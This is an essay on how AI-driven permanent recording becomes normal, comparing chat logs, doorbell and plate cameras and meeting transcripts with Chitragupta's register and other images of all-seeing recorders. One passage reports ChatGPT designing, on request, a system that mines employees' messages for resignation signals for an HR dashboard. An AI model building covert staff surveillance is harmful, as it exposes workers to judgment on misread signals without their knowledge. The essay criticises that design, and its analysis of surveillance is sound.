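# Being permanently recorded by AI systems: the Chitragupta metaphor and how constant record-keeping becomes normal

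## What it means to be permanently recorded

A permanent record is stored data about a person's acts or words with no reliable date of deletion. It may not last forever, but the person it describes can't know when it will be deleted. Governments, churches and schools have kept such records for centuries, but a clerk had to decide that an event was worth writing down. Phones, payment systems, cameras and chatbots now log events as a side effect of their normal operation, and AI models can search and summarise the logs without a person reading them. *Living Life in Surveillance*, an essay on Prasad Modak's blog, compares the result to the register of Chitragupta, the scribe who in Hindu tradition writes down everything each person does.

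OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Surveillance cameras are harder to count. *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* (2023), from the market analysts ABI Research, estimates that 765 million were installed in 2022 and forecasts 1.2 billion for 2030. Steady growth between those two points would give about 960 million in 2026, though that figure could easily be off by a hundred million. Most of the cameras are in China, which has more than 600 million according to the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney, in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026). The user and camera totals measure different things, since people choose to type into a chatbot but can be filmed without choosing to be.

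### One ordinary day

An office worker in an American suburb answers a few messages before breakfast. The app records her words, the time, the recipient and often when the recipient opened the message. If the app uses end-to-end encryption, only the phones at either end can decode the text, so the company running the app can't read it. The company may still have a list of who wrote to whom and when. The friend she wrote to also has a full copy, which he can keep or forward for as long as he likes.

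A woman asks ChatGPT about a lump in her neck. Her question and the reply stay in her account until she deletes them. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from her screen at once, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from her identity or has to keep it longer for security or legal reasons. If she saved a file from the chat to her library, the file stays there after she deletes the chat. If she had used a "temporary" chat, which never appears in her history, OpenAI could still have kept a copy for up to 30 days.

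So the chat has a deletion date, with exceptions she can't check. The legal exception applied in 2025, when a court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. Whose account she used also matters. On versions sold to large employers, the employer's administrators set how long chats are kept, according to OpenAI's response to the Times's data demands. Since May 2026 the terms have also let those administrators view and export any conversation in the workspace, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas's entry on *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*. If she asked about the lump from her work account, her employer may be able to read the conversation.

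On the drive to the office she passes a licence-plate camera made by Flock Safety. *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reports that Flock's cameras stand in thousands of American communities and take billions of plate photos a month. Hackers pulled down one of these cameras and extracted its data. In 21 days it had logged about 50,200 vehicles and generated roughly 1.6 million images, about 28 each time a vehicle went by, according to Security Today's *Hackers Reverse Engineer Stolen Flock Surveillance Camera Data* (2026). Flock says that its customers own this data and that it cannot override a police department's choice to work with a federal agency.

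When someone pays for lunch by card, the bank stores the amount, the time and the name of the café, generally for years, and the café's till stores the list of what they ate. With cash, the bank would record only a withdrawal. These records exist even if neither business is curious about the customer, so they are available if somebody else later becomes curious. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), argues that the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, doesn't cover data that a bank, phone company or email provider holds about them. That is about right as constitutional law for bank records, but too strong as a general statement. In 2018 the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for a week or more of phone-location history, and statutes also put some limits on access.

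In the afternoon she joins a video call that the organiser is recording, and makes a sour remark about a client that everyone present would otherwise have forgotten by evening. The software records her voice and face, and commonly produces a transcript and a summary. The file usually sits in the organiser's or the employer's account, where she can't delete it. The other people on the call can probably read it, as can anyone they forward it to, the company's administrators, and opposing lawyers if the client sues. General-purpose chatbots are starting to offer this sort of tool too. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a write-up of OpenAI's developer conference by the Chinese outlet iFeng, notes that the company announced a meeting plug-in for ChatGPT in September 2026.

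### Capture, retention, machine reading, use

"Being recorded" can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about it are often worried about different ones.

Capture turns an event into data, for example through a camera, microphone or chat log. Retention is how long the data is kept and who keeps it. Machine reading is when an AI model searches, summarises or judges stored data without a person looking at it. Drawing on the Financial Times, Schneier reports in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) that intelligence officers can now search hours of city video by typing a description, such as two men handing a bag to each other. Use is whatever someone then does with the data or the model's reading of it, whether for or against the person recorded.

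The steps can happen in a different order, and some may never happen. Most captured video is probably erased unwatched. Conversely, OpenAI announced a service at the same September conference that reads conversations to check for safety problems with little or no retention, since it doesn't store their content.

A basic doorbell camera films a courier putting down a parcel. The clip expires after a few hours, no software analyses it, and the householder looks only if the parcel goes missing. The courier is a bystander, someone recorded by another person's device without having chosen to use it, but she loses very little. Changing one step at a time while keeping the others the same shows how much each step matters.

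If the householder tilts the camera up to film the pavement, only capture changes. The record now includes people who never came near the door, such as the neighbour's children or whoever visits the house opposite on Thursday afternoons.

The search for Nancy Guthrie, who disappeared from her Arizona home in early 2026, showed that video can remain in storage after its owner loses access to it. She had a Google Nest doorbell camera but no paid subscription, and on a free plan Google should have deleted any video within three to six hours. According to Fortune's February 2026 report, the county sheriff first said that no footage existed. More than a week into the search, investigators recovered pictures of a masked person at her door from what they called "residual data located in backend systems". In CBS News's *Cybersecurity experts explain how surveillance footage of Nancy Guthrie's home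 was recovered*, the security expert Alex Stamos said the system probably marks a video as deleted and hides it from the user, but keeps the data until something else needs the space. Google did not explain what had happened, so this is an informed guess. The camera had recorded no more than usual, but the FBI could still obtain a clip that Guthrie herself could no longer have opened, in this case to help her.

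Machine reading changes the courier's position most. Amazon's Ring doorbells and Google's Nest cameras now offer features that measure a face, store the measurement, match it on the next visit and let the householder add a name. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) traces the effect on delivery drivers, who Amazon says typically make at least 150 stops a day. Each of those 150 households might once have had a clip of somebody with a parcel, but with the feature on, any of them can have a profile of a particular driver, going back to her first delivery. The measurement is itself new stored data, so machine reading also adds to what is retained. Three proposed class actions, which CNET reported in October 2026, allege that Amazon and Google make these faceprints of people who never agreed to it. Both companies have switched the features off in Illinois, where the law on biometric consent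 is strictest, and say that they protect the data. Separate households hold the profiles, so a driver's whole round would become visible only if someone combined them.

Linking record systems changes how recordings are used. In 2025 Ring and Flock planned to let doorbell owners share footage in response to police requests through Flock's systems. The plan required no new cameras or longer storage, but it would have made the same footage available to police, who can make arrests. The companies dropped the plan in February 2026, before launch, and both said that no customer's video ever reached Flock.

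A single change can also benefit the person being recorded. In August 2026, Ring said it would make a new encryption standard the default for users worldwide (Wilmot, 2026, *Ring is changing how it protects your security camera footage*). Encryption doesn't change what the cameras record, but it limits who can view the footage. It doesn't help the courier if she's worried about the householder.

Recording is surveillance when someone systematically collects or reads data about people in order to influence, manage or judge them. A chat log that a user keeps so she can find an old recipe isn't surveillance, but it becomes surveillance if an administrator goes through it every Friday to see who might be looking for another job. Because the definition depends on purpose, data can become material for surveillance years after it was recorded, even if no one installs anything new.

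### How to tell whether recording has become a norm

A social norm is a shared rule of conduct, made up of what people see others do and what they think others approve of. These two parts can differ. For example, everyone on a street may own a camera doorbell and still think it rude to film a neighbour's garden.

Normalisation is the process by which a practice once thought to need justification becomes expected. The writer Doug Belshaw gives an everyday example in *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away*, comparing his own childhood with that of his two teenagers. Messaging apps now show by default that someone has read a message, friends follow each other's location on a map, and cameras read number plates on the road. People treat all of this as normal. Modak's essay describes how it feels to them: "We do not feel watched; we feel assisted."

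These are impressions, and firmer evidence would help. Adoption is the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. AppleInsider's report on the end of the Flock deal points out that Ring's Search Party, a feature that scans footage from participating doorbells for a lost dog, is on unless the owner turns it off. A count of participating households therefore mostly measures how many people haven't opened the settings menu. High adoption does establish the first half of a norm, what people see others do, but it doesn't show whether anyone approves.

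Absence of objection is better evidence of acceptance, provided that people know what is going on. In February 2026, Ring advertised its Search Party feature during the Super Bowl. Viewers called the advert sinister and asked whether the same network could track people, and some said they would switch the feature off. Senator Edward Markey told Amazon that the reaction "confirmed public opposition" to Ring's monitoring. That claims too much, because the people who post angrily may not represent the public. But the feature already existed, and many people objected only after a thirty-second advert showed them what it did, so their earlier silence can't have been approval. In other cases, people may know about the monitoring and dislike it but see no point in saying so, and an observer can't distinguish their silence from consent.

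The best evidence that recording has become normal would be suspicion of people who refuse it. If a colleague asks the organiser to stop recording a meeting and the others wonder what she has to hide, then the person objecting has to justify herself, rather than the person recording, and that is what normalisation means. Modak describes people who go back to simple phones, pay in cash and cover their laptop cameras, and he calls this "a modern form of civil disobedience". If paying in cash can look like a protest, then expectations have changed. But this is one essayist's impression. Testing whether it holds generally would require asking people what they think of those who pay in cash, or observing how they treat them.

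By these tests, home cameras in the United States are very common but still contested. Read receipts are probably closer to being normal. The answer probably differs from one kind of recording to another.

Three questions remain open. The first is how people come to accept being recorded, since few could name the day they agreed to it. The second is what recording does to them: whether they behave better, whether they hold back lawful things they would otherwise have said, and how it affects their work and their trust in each other. The third is how accurate the familiar images of recording are, which matters because people reason from them. Someone who pictures a divine scribe will expect one complete register and a judgment at the end, but at least half a dozen keepers recorded parts of the office worker's day, and none had a complete record.

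## Chitragupta's register and its use as an image for AI

Chitragupta is the registrar of Yama, the Hindu god of death. Short retellings describe him as a scribe with a pen and a perfect book. The version that priests recite at Hindu funerals is more complicated. It includes several sets of witnesses, a judge who checks what he already knows, and various ways for the dead to receive a lighter punishment.

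That version comes from the *Garuda Purana Saroddhara*. A Purana is a long Sanskrit compilation of myth, ritual and law, and the Saroddhara ("extracted essence") is a later digest that Navanidhirama wrote for people who found the older works too hard. Wood and Subrahmanyam (1911) translated it into English as *The Garuda Purāṇa*, and people often quote it under that name. In the introduction to their edition, Sris Chandra Vasu notes that some Hindus are afraid to open the book except at a funeral, because they think it unlucky.

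### The procedure in Yama's city

The book is a conversation between the god Vishnu and Garuda, the bird he rides. In chapter 3, Vishnu describes what happens when a sinner reaches Yama's city after a year's journey. People in the city hear the sinner crying and tell the doorkeeper, who reports the sinner's good and evil deeds to Chitragupta. Chitragupta then reports them to Yama, also called the King of Justice.

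Yama already knows these sinners well, but he questions Chitragupta about them anyway. Chitragupta, though "all-knowing", in turn asks the Shravanas, whose name means listeners. They are sons of the creator god Brahma who wander through heaven, earth and the underworld, hear and see from far off, and report everything that people say and do, "openly and secretly". Their wives keep watch on women. The Shravanas know people's thoughts as well as their words and actions. The sun, moon, fire, wind, sky, earth and water also know what a person does, as do day and night, the two twilights and the person's own heart.

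Yama summons sinners only after he has made sure of their sins. He appears on a buffalo, with thirty-two arms, and has Chitragupta address them. Chitragupta asks why they sinned, tells them their misery is now unavoidable, and adds that Yama treats beggars and the wealthy equally. They have no answer. Yama then orders the punishment, and his messengers carry it out.

Oddly, Yama and Chitragupta keep asking questions when both already know the answer, perhaps because a court has to establish guilt before it sentences anyone, however sure the judge is. The register is also used to reward virtuous people, who enter the city by other gates. Yama gets up to welcome them, offers them a throne and washes their feet.

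Once the beatings start, the sinners beg the messengers for forgiveness. The messengers reply that only Hari, another name for Vishnu, forgives faults, and that they just punish as ordered. People who want leniency have to arrange it earlier or rely on their heirs to do so. Austerity, charity and truthful speech please the Shravanas, who can then grant heaven. Gifts of iron, salt, cotton, sesame and gold appease Chitragupta and his colleagues. Giving a cow to a learned Brahmin with the proper rites gets the donor across a river of blood and pus on the way to the city. A son can make such gifts for his dying father.

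Vasu criticised the trade this encouraged. He wrote that penances had become "a farce in Modern India", with prices from a cowrie shell to thousands of rupees. He also described an old dispute in which one school held that no penance could cancel a sin. The view that won allows penance for minor sins, but for intentional mortal sins it accepts only penances that kill the penitent. Priests may no longer prescribe those, so people who commit such sins go to hell whatever they pay.

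Punishment in hell is temporary, though some sentences last until "the end of the age". Chapter 3 ends with a sinner returning to earth "purified" after going through the torments in order. According to Vasu, the reborn soul does not remember the punishment but keeps a sharper conscience.

### Ajamila and the wrong Vasudev

The Saroddhara briefly mentions a man named Ajamila who escaped all this. His full story is in another Purana, which Tagare's *Bhagavata Purana* (1950) gives in English. Ajamila is a learned and gentle Brahmin until he comes across a drunken couple embracing, falls for the woman and leaves his wife. He supports his new household by gambling, fraud, theft and holding people for ransom. After some eighty-eight years, three of Yama's messengers come for him with nooses. Terrified, he calls out to his youngest son, Narayana, who is playing some way off. Narayana is also a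 name of Vishnu, so Vishnu's messengers arrive and stop the arrest.

Yama's servants list mostly the same witnesses as in the Saroddhara, plus cows. They recount Ajamila's life from his virtuous youth onward, and say that he did nothing to atone for his sins and needs punishment to purify him. Vishnu's messengers don't dispute these facts. In Tagare's version of the next chapter, they argue that by saying the name he has already atoned for the sins of tens of millions of lives, even though he was only calling his son. They compare the name to a strong medicine, which works even if the patient doesn't know what he has swallowed. Ajamila goes free, repents and takes up a religious life beside the Ganges.

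Yama's servants go home confused because they had thought he was the supreme judge. The story continues in Bhaktivedanta VedaBase's *Yamarāja Instructs His Messengers*, a devotional translation by the founder of the Hare Krishna movement. The servants complain that if several judges disagree, their orders will cancel out. Yama tells them that someone is above him and that devotees are outside his jurisdiction, and he asks Vishnu to pardon the arrest. So the record of Ajamila's crimes was accurate but didn't determine what happened to him, and a more complete record wouldn't have either.

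*Near Death Experiences in India* (1986), by the Indian psychologist Satwant Pasricha and the American psychiatrist Ian Stevenson, collects 16 accounts from Indians who recovered after seeming to die. In a typical account, messengers take the sick person to an official with a book or papers, who finds that the messengers have brought the wrong person and sends that person back. Stevenson called these "bureaucratic bungling cases", according to Tucker's (2016) review of Pasricha's book *Can the Mind Survive beyond Death*.

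Four of the accounts appear in *Near-Death Experiences and Hinduism*, from IANDS, an association for the study of near-death experiences. Vasudev Pandey was about ten when his family took him for dead and carried him to the cremation ground. He remembered a dreadful figure, whom he identified as Yama, shouting at the attendants that he had sent for Vasudev the gardener because the garden was drying up: "You have brought Vasudev the student." When the boy came round, the gardener was standing by his bed in good health, but by the next morning the gardener was dead. Chhajju Bania, a trader, heard the clerks say that they wanted Chhajju the potter. Durga Jatav said that his captors cut off his legs at the knee when he tried to run away, and that the officials only afterwards found that his name wasn't on their list. When he asked how he was supposed to go home without feet, they showed him several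 pairs of legs and he picked out his own.

These stories are weak evidence for an afterlife. In six cases informants said that the right person had died at about the same time, but the researchers didn't verify those deaths. Chhajju's wife remembered him saying that the clerks wanted a weaver. All but one of Pasricha's Indian subjects had their experiences at home, so Tucker says they may have been ill rather than dying. Vasudev's mother read scriptures that described Yama, and the boy knew all about him. *The dying-moment dream hypothesis* (Kayış, 2026) suggests that a dying brain makes a last dream out of the person's memories and the images of their culture. The proposed brain mechanism is speculative, but even without it, cultural memories and images could explain why a Hindu patient might meet clerks, and why, as Blackmore (1993) notes, none of the 16 reported the tunnels and bright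 lights familiar from Western accounts.

The stories are better evidence of what people expect from a heavenly records office. In them, the list is right but the staff match it to the wrong man, usually because two men have the same name.

### Who uses the image, and for what

Prasad Modak's blog retells a legend in which Chitragupta exists because Yama used to get confused and send some souls to the wrong place. Brahma meditated on the problem for thousands of years, and when he opened his eyes Chitragupta was standing in front of him.

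Modak tells this story in his January 2026 essay on surveillance. After several pages of worry about phones, spyware and medical scans, he describes his unease to an unnamed Professor, who answers with one word, "Chitragupta". The Professor calls the register "the longest surveillance operation in human history", with perfect logs, no system failures and "No right to be forgotten". The comparison is partly a joke, and the essay also calls Chitragupta a "cosmic compliance officer". Modak's serious point is that machines now measure steps, clicks and purchases with great precision but can't account for conscience or empathy. He ends by asking readers to think about their own record of good and bad.

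Devdutt Pattanaik, who writes popular books on Hindu mythology, contrasts two ideas of God in *Is God judge or accountant* (2016), a column for the newspaper Mid-day. He argues that the Abrahamic God is a judge, who measures people against rules and can forgive them, while the Hindu God is an accountant. Chitragupta's book shows what each creature owes to its ancestors, the gods, nature and other people, and creatures are reborn until they clear their debts. The column isn't about computers, but the same distinction can be applied to the records they keep. A bank's record of an unpaid loan is an accountant's record, whereas a software label such as "suspicious" or "disloyal" is already a judgment.

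The debt model oversimplifies the Saroddhara, in which Chitragupta scolds sinners for their lust and anger and Yama punishes them for breaking rules. Pattanaik acknowledges that people now tend to sort deeds into good and bad, and says that the debt model is the older, Vedic one.

His later column, *Accounting Rivals and Saints* (2024) in the Economic Times, is about human record-keepers. The Kayasthas are a caste of scribes and accountants who competed with Brahmins for posts at court from the tenth century, and they claim descent from Chitragupta. Pattanaik adds three legends of saints who handled royal money and were accused of embezzlement. One of them, Basavanna, kept the accounts of a king's treasury and was famous for feeding visiting sages. Rivals said he was paying for the food with the king's money. An inquiry cleared him, but he and the king parted ways. Pattanaik concludes that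 people who kept the registers could easily manipulate them, and that others could use the same registers against the keepers. The column is a useful correction to the image of the perfect scribe, because real scribes had careers, rivals and employers that could affect their records.

Other Indian commentators come close to the image without naming Chitragupta. Kaushal (2026), in *We taught machines our paperwork*, argues that AI does well in a bureaucracy because it can hold an entire legal code in memory, while a human official knows only a fraction of the rules. The physicist Nishant Sahdev writes of a "digital samsara" (samsara is the cycle of death and rebirth). Similar Western images include recording angels and the panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates can't tell when a guard is looking.

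All of this is commentary rather than a research tradition. Modak and Pattanaik offer their comparisons in a blog post and two newspaper columns, and neither tests them. The comparison is still worth making carefully, because both the register and the systems people liken to it have specific features that can be compared.

### How real records compare with the register

Chitragupta's register omits nothing, but no digital record is that complete, as the office worker's scattered records showed. The Shravanas, the sun and the wind are a better image of digital record-keeping than Chitragupta alone, because they are many separate observers. However, they all report to one office, while commercial record-keepers mostly don't send their records to a single place.

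Governments can link records more easily than before. *Datafication and the Erosion of Citizenship Rights* (Narayanan and Ramesh, 2026) follows a person born in rural India. Soon after birth, she gets a number in Aadhaar, the national identity system. She later gets a student card and a health number, and other registries record her land and credit. The state will probably hold a fuller record of people who need more from it.

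In the Saroddhara, Chitragupta is "never mistaken" about which deeds are good and which are evil, or about who did them. A real system can get either wrong. The messengers who fetched Vasudev had the wrong man, and a face-recognition system makes the same error when it matches a camera image to the wrong person. A system can also misclassify people and their acts. Narayanan and Ramesh argue that India's digital welfare system forces complicated social identities into data categories and obscures the resulting errors. The error in Vasudev's case was easier to detect, because Yama could see that the boy in front of him was not a gardener.

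The difference is greatest for intention. The Shravanas know what people think, and the heart is a witness, whereas software can only infer intention from what it records. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes a system that the chatbot designed, when asked, to monitor a company's internal communications. The system would collect email, Slack messages and document revision histories, and look for lasting negative sentiment, a sudden drop in collaboration and phrases about resigning. The human resources department would get a weekly dashboard. This was a design and not a working product, but it has a clear weakness. An employee whose messages turn gloomy and who stops working with colleagues may be planning to leave, or her father may be dying, and those signals would not show the reason, which Chitragupta would know.

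The register is less impartial than Chitragupta claims, because his worshippers can escape punishment. Gifts appease him, and the messengers scold one group of sinners for never repeating his mantra, "along with which torment cannot exist". The rich can also afford to give more cows, though Vishnu says that the size of a gift doesn't matter to him and that a poor man can earn the same merit by listening to the book. The rules themselves are unequal, so enforcing them consistently would still be unjust. A Shudra, a member of the lowest of the four traditional classes, falls into the river of blood for studying the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, and a woman on the road to Yama's city laments that she was born a woman because of her sins in former lives.

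Software can have the same problem, because an algorithm can apply an unfair rule equally to everyone. It can also burden some people more because the authorities target them with it. In Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026), the human rights organisation Amnesty International says automation and facial recognition in India disproportionately affect the poor and marginalised. This is a campaigner's accusation, but it fits what Narayanan and Ramesh describe.

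Only Yama's court reads the register, and only after the last entry. If a man steals at twenty and repays the money at thirty, the court sees both, but an employer or police officer who searches his record when he is twenty-five sees only the theft. Machine reading makes such early and repeated searches easy. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Y Combinator "Customer Surveillance" Startup*, describes Outlit, a company whose AI agents constantly watch other businesses' customers and compile dossiers on them. Outlit predicts that every company will soon assign an agent to every customer. That is a sales pitch, but the hours a person needs to read a file used to protect most people, and they no longer do. Readers can also act before anything has happened. Modak himself says that power now goes by "Not what you did, but what you are likely to do", although his Professor's register makes no predictions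 and is finally assessed only at death.

Chitragupta's book is used only to decide what happens to a soul, and it counts good deeds along with bad ones. Human records, by contrast, are prone to function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the one that justified it. *Accountability Capture* (2025) examines records meant to keep AI accountable by letting outsiders check a company. Some participants said that their organisations also used these records for "keeping an eye on employees", or to track any who "go rogue".

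Chitragupta records and Yama decides, and some governments intend a similar division of labour. Under India's new rural employment law, AI will flag possible irregularities in village works and officials will make the final decision, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026). The jobs scheme is a counterexample, at least on paper, to Kaushal's too sweeping claim that for loans, university places and bail, increasingly "no human makes the final call". How much protection the official provides depends on what he does with a flag. Yama asks Chitragupta, who asks the Shravanas, whereas an official who approves every flag without looking at the village works leaves the decision to the software.

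The accused in Yama's court stay silent while Chitragupta speaks, and the messengers refuse to listen to them. Ajamila does better because others argue for him and there is an authority above Yama. Indians who want to challenge a government AI system may have neither advantage. In August 2026 a lawyer asked India's Supreme Court to make the government disclose every high-risk AI system its ministries and agencies use in welfare, policing, surveillance and content regulation. The Pioneer's *Supreme Court asks Govt to consider AI ethics guidelines* (2026) reports that the judges said they were "not the experts" and left the government to consider his suggestions. India's data protection law also lets the government exempt any of its own agencies, and Oxford Human Rights Hub's *AI, Surveillance and Privacy in India* says the law provides no practical remedy for breaches of privacy. The dead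 hear the charges against them, but a person flagged by an AI system may not know it, and then even a fair appeal process would be little use to her.

The Professor's phrase "No right to be forgotten" is only half true of Chitragupta. Vishnu tells Garuda that karma, the moral residue of a person's acts, doesn't fade even in "thousands of millions of ages" unless the person experiences its results. Once she has, the deed no longer counts, though it may stay in the book. Devotion can also burn up sins sooner. Digital records have no such rule built in. Someone can lose a job at thirty over a photograph from a student party, and then lose another at forty over the same photograph.

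Sahdev's *The Algorithmic Afterlife* (2025) makes the religious version of this argument. He writes that his ancestors sought moksha, or release from rebirth, and that engineers have built a cycle that offers no release, in which data about the dead is still used to train AI models. He says Facebook already holds more than 40 million profiles of people who have died. He overstates his case in calling deletion an illusion, since companies do delete data and some laws require them to, although users can rarely check that it has been deleted.

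### Does the image excuse recording or set a standard for it?

The Professor brings up Chitragupta to deflate Modak's complaint, saying that Modak has been talking as if surveillance were a modern invention. If a god has been doing it since creation, objecting to a doorbell camera sounds naive. Modak's closing appeal to readers to examine their own record also moves attention from the people who keep records to the people in them. The image can also give real record-keepers a dignity they haven't earned. A scribal caste had an obvious interest in tracing its descent to a scribe who never errs, and a company that sells monitoring software would have the same interest in being compared to him.

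None of these essays contains evidence about how readers respond. Psychologists have tested whether people behave better when they believe a god is watching, but that is a separate question. Likening record-keepers to Chitragupta flatters them, but the comparison is more useful for showing where they fall short. No company could honestly claim everything it implies: that the company's system never identifies the wrong person, knows what people meant, uses the data for a single purpose and stops holding a deed against someone who has been punished for it.

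Taking the whole register as a standard is dangerous, however, because anyone who complains that a record is incomplete or misreads people's motives can be told that the system needs more data. A manager who accepts that email gives a poor picture of his staff could decide to add microphones. The features most worth copying don't require anyone to know everything. An official can check the evidence before acting on it, as Durga Jatav's captors could have done by consulting their correct list before they cut off his legs. A higher authority can overrule the official, and a punishment can end.

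## Other images of an all-seeing recorder

A doorbell camera could as easily remind someone of Big Brother as of Chitragupta, but the two images raise different worries. Such images differ in who reads the record, whether the person recorded knows about it, whether they can respond to it, whether anyone ever erases it, and what it is for.

### Angels, a yearly book and a private ledger

The Quran describes recording angels in a chapter about the last day. In Yusuf Ali's translation, *The Holy Quran* (1934), on the website Sacred Texts, the angels in verses 82:10–12 are "Kind and honourable", and they protect people and write down their deeds. Later tradition gives each person two of these angels, one on the right for good deeds and one on the left for bad. Believers know about the record all their lives, and on the last day they receive it as a book and read it themselves. According to another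 verse, God will turn the evil deeds of those who repent into good ones.

Ibn Abbas, a cousin of Muhammad, passed on a saying that the scribes leave people alone while they relieve themselves, wash or are ritually impure. So even people who believed in total recording expected exceptions. Muhammad Asad, a twentieth-century translator whose notes appear in Alim's *Surah 82. Al-Infitar, Ayah 12*, suggests that the recorder is a person's own conscience. On that reading, no other human can search the record.

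In Jewish tradition, God opens the Book of Life at the new year each autumn, writes down who will live through the coming year, and seals the decision ten days later, on the Day of Atonement. Prayer, repentance and charity during those days can soften the decision. Everyone therefore gets a fresh review each year, which neither Chitragupta nor most companies offer. A medieval prayer for the same days describes a book of remembrance that reads itself and contains every person's signature. This closely resembles machine reading of data such as location history, though few users have signed those records.

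In China, people kept the record on themselves. The ledgers of merit and demerit listed good and bad deeds with points for each, and they became popular in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, according to the historian Cynthia Brokaw's *The Ledgers of Merit and Demerit* (1991). *Ledger of Merits and Demerits*, from the FYSK Daoist Culture Centre, describes the routine. Each evening the user compared his day with the list and gave himself marks. He totalled them every month and year and carried the balance forward. He wrote down only the marks, not the deeds, so anyone who seized the book would have learned very little.

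In one ledger described on Sacred Texts, stopping a fight earns 3 points and keeping a promise earns 1. Malicious gossip loses 3, while betraying a neighbour's secrets loses 50. The compiler evidently thought people had a right to keep secrets from their neighbours, even though spirits were watching them.

The spirits were there partly to prevent cheating. Reed College's *The Records of Life and Death* quotes a tract in which three worm spirits inside the body report a person's misdeeds to heaven once every sixty days, and the Kitchen God reports at the end of each month. A grave offence shortens the person's life by twelve years and a small one by a hundred days. But Bartlett's review of *The Ledgers of Merit and Demerit* describes the ledgers' purpose as helping people realise the good in themselves. A step counter also records what people do to help them improve, but its maker often has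 a copy of the results.

Most of these schemes rely on a keeper who knows everything and means well. In *Of wicked wizards and indigo jackals* (2022), the legal scholar Burkhard Schafer asks whether that should reassure anyone. In the Garden of Eden, a perfectly good God watched everything, yet Adam and Eve still tried to hide from him, and failed. Schafer compares trusting such a God with the argument that people with nothing to fear have nothing to hide.

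Schafer contrasts them with Parvati, a goddess from the same Hindu tradition as the divine registrar Chitragupta. Parvati made a boy out of sandalwood paste to guard her door while she bathed. When her husband Shiva cut off the boy's head to get in, she threatened to destroy creation until Shiva had the boy brought back to life, with an elephant's head, as the god Ganesha.

### The tower, the telescreen and the file

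The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described his panopticon in letters from Russia in 1787. It was a ring of cells around a central post, from which inspectors could see every prisoner without being seen, as Krishna (2020) explains in *Revisiting the concepts of Panopticon and Synopticon*. A prisoner who cannot tell when someone is looking is safest behaving all the time. Bentham thought the design would also suit factories, hospitals, workhouses and schools.

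The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the panopticon famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He argued that its prisoners end up supervising themselves, even when nobody is at the central post, and that modern institutions discipline people in much the same way.

This mechanism works only if people know about the inspector. A hidden camera may help catch a thief, but it can't make him cautious beforehand. The mechanism doesn't require a record, and would work even if the inspectors forgot everything by evening. The panopticon is therefore a good image for a workplace camera with a warning sign, but not for phone-company logs that customers rarely think about. Software that reads every feed would also change the prisoner's reasoning, because he would no longer have to guess when he was being watched.

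The sociologist Thomas Mathiesen argued in 1997 that the many now also watch the few, mainly through television. He called this the synopticon. Krishna applies the term to India during the pandemic, arguing that a hostile public watched the "risk groups" that databases had identified. His essay is a polemic, but what he describes could happen wherever officials publish or leak a list.

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the Thought Police watch and listen to people through telescreens on their walls. People can't tell when they are being watched. The purpose is obedience, even in thought, and the accused have no real chance to answer. The state also destroys evidence about itself. The main character, Winston Smith, rewrites old newspapers to match whatever the ruling party now claims.

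People still turn first to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for an image of an all-seeing recorder. After the 2013 disclosures about mass data collection by the US National Security Agency, sales of the novel rose 7,000% in a day, according to Nextgov's *Why Should We Even Care If the Government Is Collecting Our Data?* (2013). That figure probably reflects a jump in Amazon's sales rankings rather than the number of copies sold.

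In *Privacy and Power* (2001), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argued that Franz Kafka's *The Trial* captures the harm of databases better than Big Brother does. In the novel, Josef K. wakes up to find himself under arrest. A court has a file on him, but he never learns the charge or what would count as a defence. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Kafka* (2011), Solove says that such problems often don't inhibit people, and that they arise because an institution uses people's information to make important decisions without giving them a say in how it is used.

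Kafka's court also rarely, if ever, destroys a file. A painter who knows the judges tells K. that a full acquittal would destroy the whole file, but he has never known anyone to get one. Some defendants do get an "apparent" acquittal, but their files stay in circulation, and any judge who picks one up can order a new arrest.

The choice of metaphor affects the choice of law. If the harm is that people hold back, the remedy is less watching. But a lender that never watched anyone could still cause harm by basing a decision on a hidden file, and the remedy for that is to let people see the file and contest it. Solove and Hartzog (2024) say most privacy laws have tried to solve Kafka's problem by giving individuals control over their data, but they doubt this is enough. In a passage quoted by TeachPrivacy, they write that "when given power, people often will give it right back", because companies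 can easily nudge them into agreeing.

Solove's argument is convincing for credit files and welfare databases, but it is weaker as a reason to stop using Orwell's comparison, because the same data can cause both harms. The intelligence officers who search hours of city video by typing a description have something very like a telescreen with an archive, and the people in the video can't see the file either. Researchers have also found that people hold back when they think someone may be watching.

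### The village where everyone knew everyone

Some people think that worries about losing privacy wrongly assume privacy was normal in the past. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, said in 2013 that privacy "may actually be an anomaly", and recalled living in a small town where everybody knew what everybody was doing. *The Transparent Society*, a forum essay, similarly argues that living without privacy is not unnatural, because people in most tribes do most things around others.

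This is about half right. Privacy as a general legal right is recent, but people wanted some privacy long before that. For most of history few people had a room of their own, yet they still made rules about looking. Schafer mentions old Hindu-law cases about whether a new window or door overlooking someone's home infringed a customary "right of privacy". The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, says that a person sharing a courtyard may not open a window opposite a neighbour's window. People presumably made such rules because they minded being overlooked.

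The usual reply to Cerf's argument is that villagers watched each other and could forget. A woman who saw her neighbour come home drunk knew that he had heard her shouting at her children. Villagers' memories faded or changed in the retelling and mostly didn't spread beyond walking distance, so someone with a bad name could move to a town where nobody had heard it. A driver whose number plate is in a police database can't see who has looked her up, and she can't escape the record by moving.

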